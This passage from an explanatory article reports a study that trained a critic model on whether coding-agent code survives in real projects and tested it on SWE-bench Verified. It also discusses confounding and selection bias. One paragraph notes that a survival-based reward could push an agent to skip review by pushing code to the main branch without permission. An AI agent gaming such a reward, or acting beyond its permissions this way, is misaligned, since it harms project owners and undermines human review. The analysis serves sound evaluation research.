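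A 4-billion-parameter network, the critic, learned to predict the features and the outcome together. Given a segment whose code fully survived and one whose code did not, the best version scored the first higher 69% of the time, compared with 65% without the features. The benefit depends on details of training, because two other ways of using the survival data with the features reached only 51% and 54%. Critics trained on benchmark tasks alone did slightly worse than chance on real outcomes, at 45% to 48%.

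Wang and colleagues then tested whether the critic's scores were useful on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems graded by automatic tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every problem four times. On the 148 problems where some of the eight attempts succeeded and others failed, the attempt the critic scored highest was successful 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for an attempt chosen at random. The choice makes no difference on the other problems, so the gain over all 500 is just under five percentage points.

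That gain probably doesn't come only from recognising good work. When the critic chose among four attempts by the same model, it gained 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. Pooling both models' attempts adds problems that one model always solves and the other never does, and on those a critic can choose correctly by favouring the better model's style.

The critic's scores also helped to decide when to stop making new attempts. Accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5 gained 17.7 points over choosing an attempt at random, and took 1.35 attempts on average instead of eight. The 17.7-point gain is hard to interpret, because a critic trained only on benchmarks gained 12.9 points from the same rule, even though the attempts it scored highest out of eight did worse than random ones.

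In a final test, the team used segments from real sessions to train a coding model that solved 46.6% of the problems beforehand.

| Segments used for training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Random | 46.2% |
| Highest critic scores | 47.8% |
| All code survived | 50.4% |

The critic's selection beat random selection by eight problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. Selecting by what had actually happened to the code worked better than selecting by the critic's prediction of what would happen.

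### Why surviving code is hard to interpret

The 24 features correlate with success differently in benchmarks and in real use. On SWE-bench, attempts with an incomplete implementation succeeded 21 percentage points less often than others, but in the real sessions the same feature made no clear difference. Several faults were associated with better outcomes. Segments in which the agent repeated a failed action at least three times, or mishandled files, succeeded about six points more often than segments without the fault, and those with risky actions five points more often. Chance does not easily explain these differences, but they do not show that making these mistakes helps an agent succeed.

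One explanation is that faults are more common in some kinds of session. Suppose that half of the sessions without loops take place in projects with lenient reviewers, where 90% of them succeed, and half in projects with strict reviewers, where 50% do. That makes 70% overall. Now suppose that a loop lowers success by five points in either kind of project, but that 80% of the sessions with loops take place in lenient projects. Their overall success rate is

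$$0.8\times85\%+0.2\times45\%=77\%,$$

seven points higher than without loops, although a loop does harm everywhere. Any difference between sessions that affects both the agent's behaviour and the fate of the code can have this effect, including the length of the task and the patience of the user.

A risky action can also affect the measure directly. The labelling instructions give the example of pushing code to a project's main branch without permission. Code that has reached the main branch may well stay there, so a reward based on whether code survives could encourage an agent to skip the review.

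The segments with known outcomes aren't a random sample either. The team could measure code survival only when it could trace a saved change to a particular segment and the request ended in a merge. If a user gave up and closed the window, the segment has no survival score, so the records underrepresent some of the failures that matter most to users. Even a merge doesn't reliably show how well the agent did, because several conversations can contribute to one request and people may fix the code before they accept it.

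Messages from users are closer to a judgement. Segments followed by a request to remove or undo work succeeded 13 points less often, the largest clear difference in the real sessions. Such a request shows that someone who knew the purpose of the task looked at the result and rejected it. It is also close to being a measure of the outcome itself, because code that a user asks to remove is unlikely to survive.

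Such records can suggest which faults to study and can train a critic that predicts outcomes somewhat better than chance. To find out whether the critic makes an agent more useful, a platform would have to let it choose among the agent's attempts in a random half of sessions, then compare what users kept in each half. Wang and colleagues tested all three uses of their critic on benchmark problems, with no users involved.
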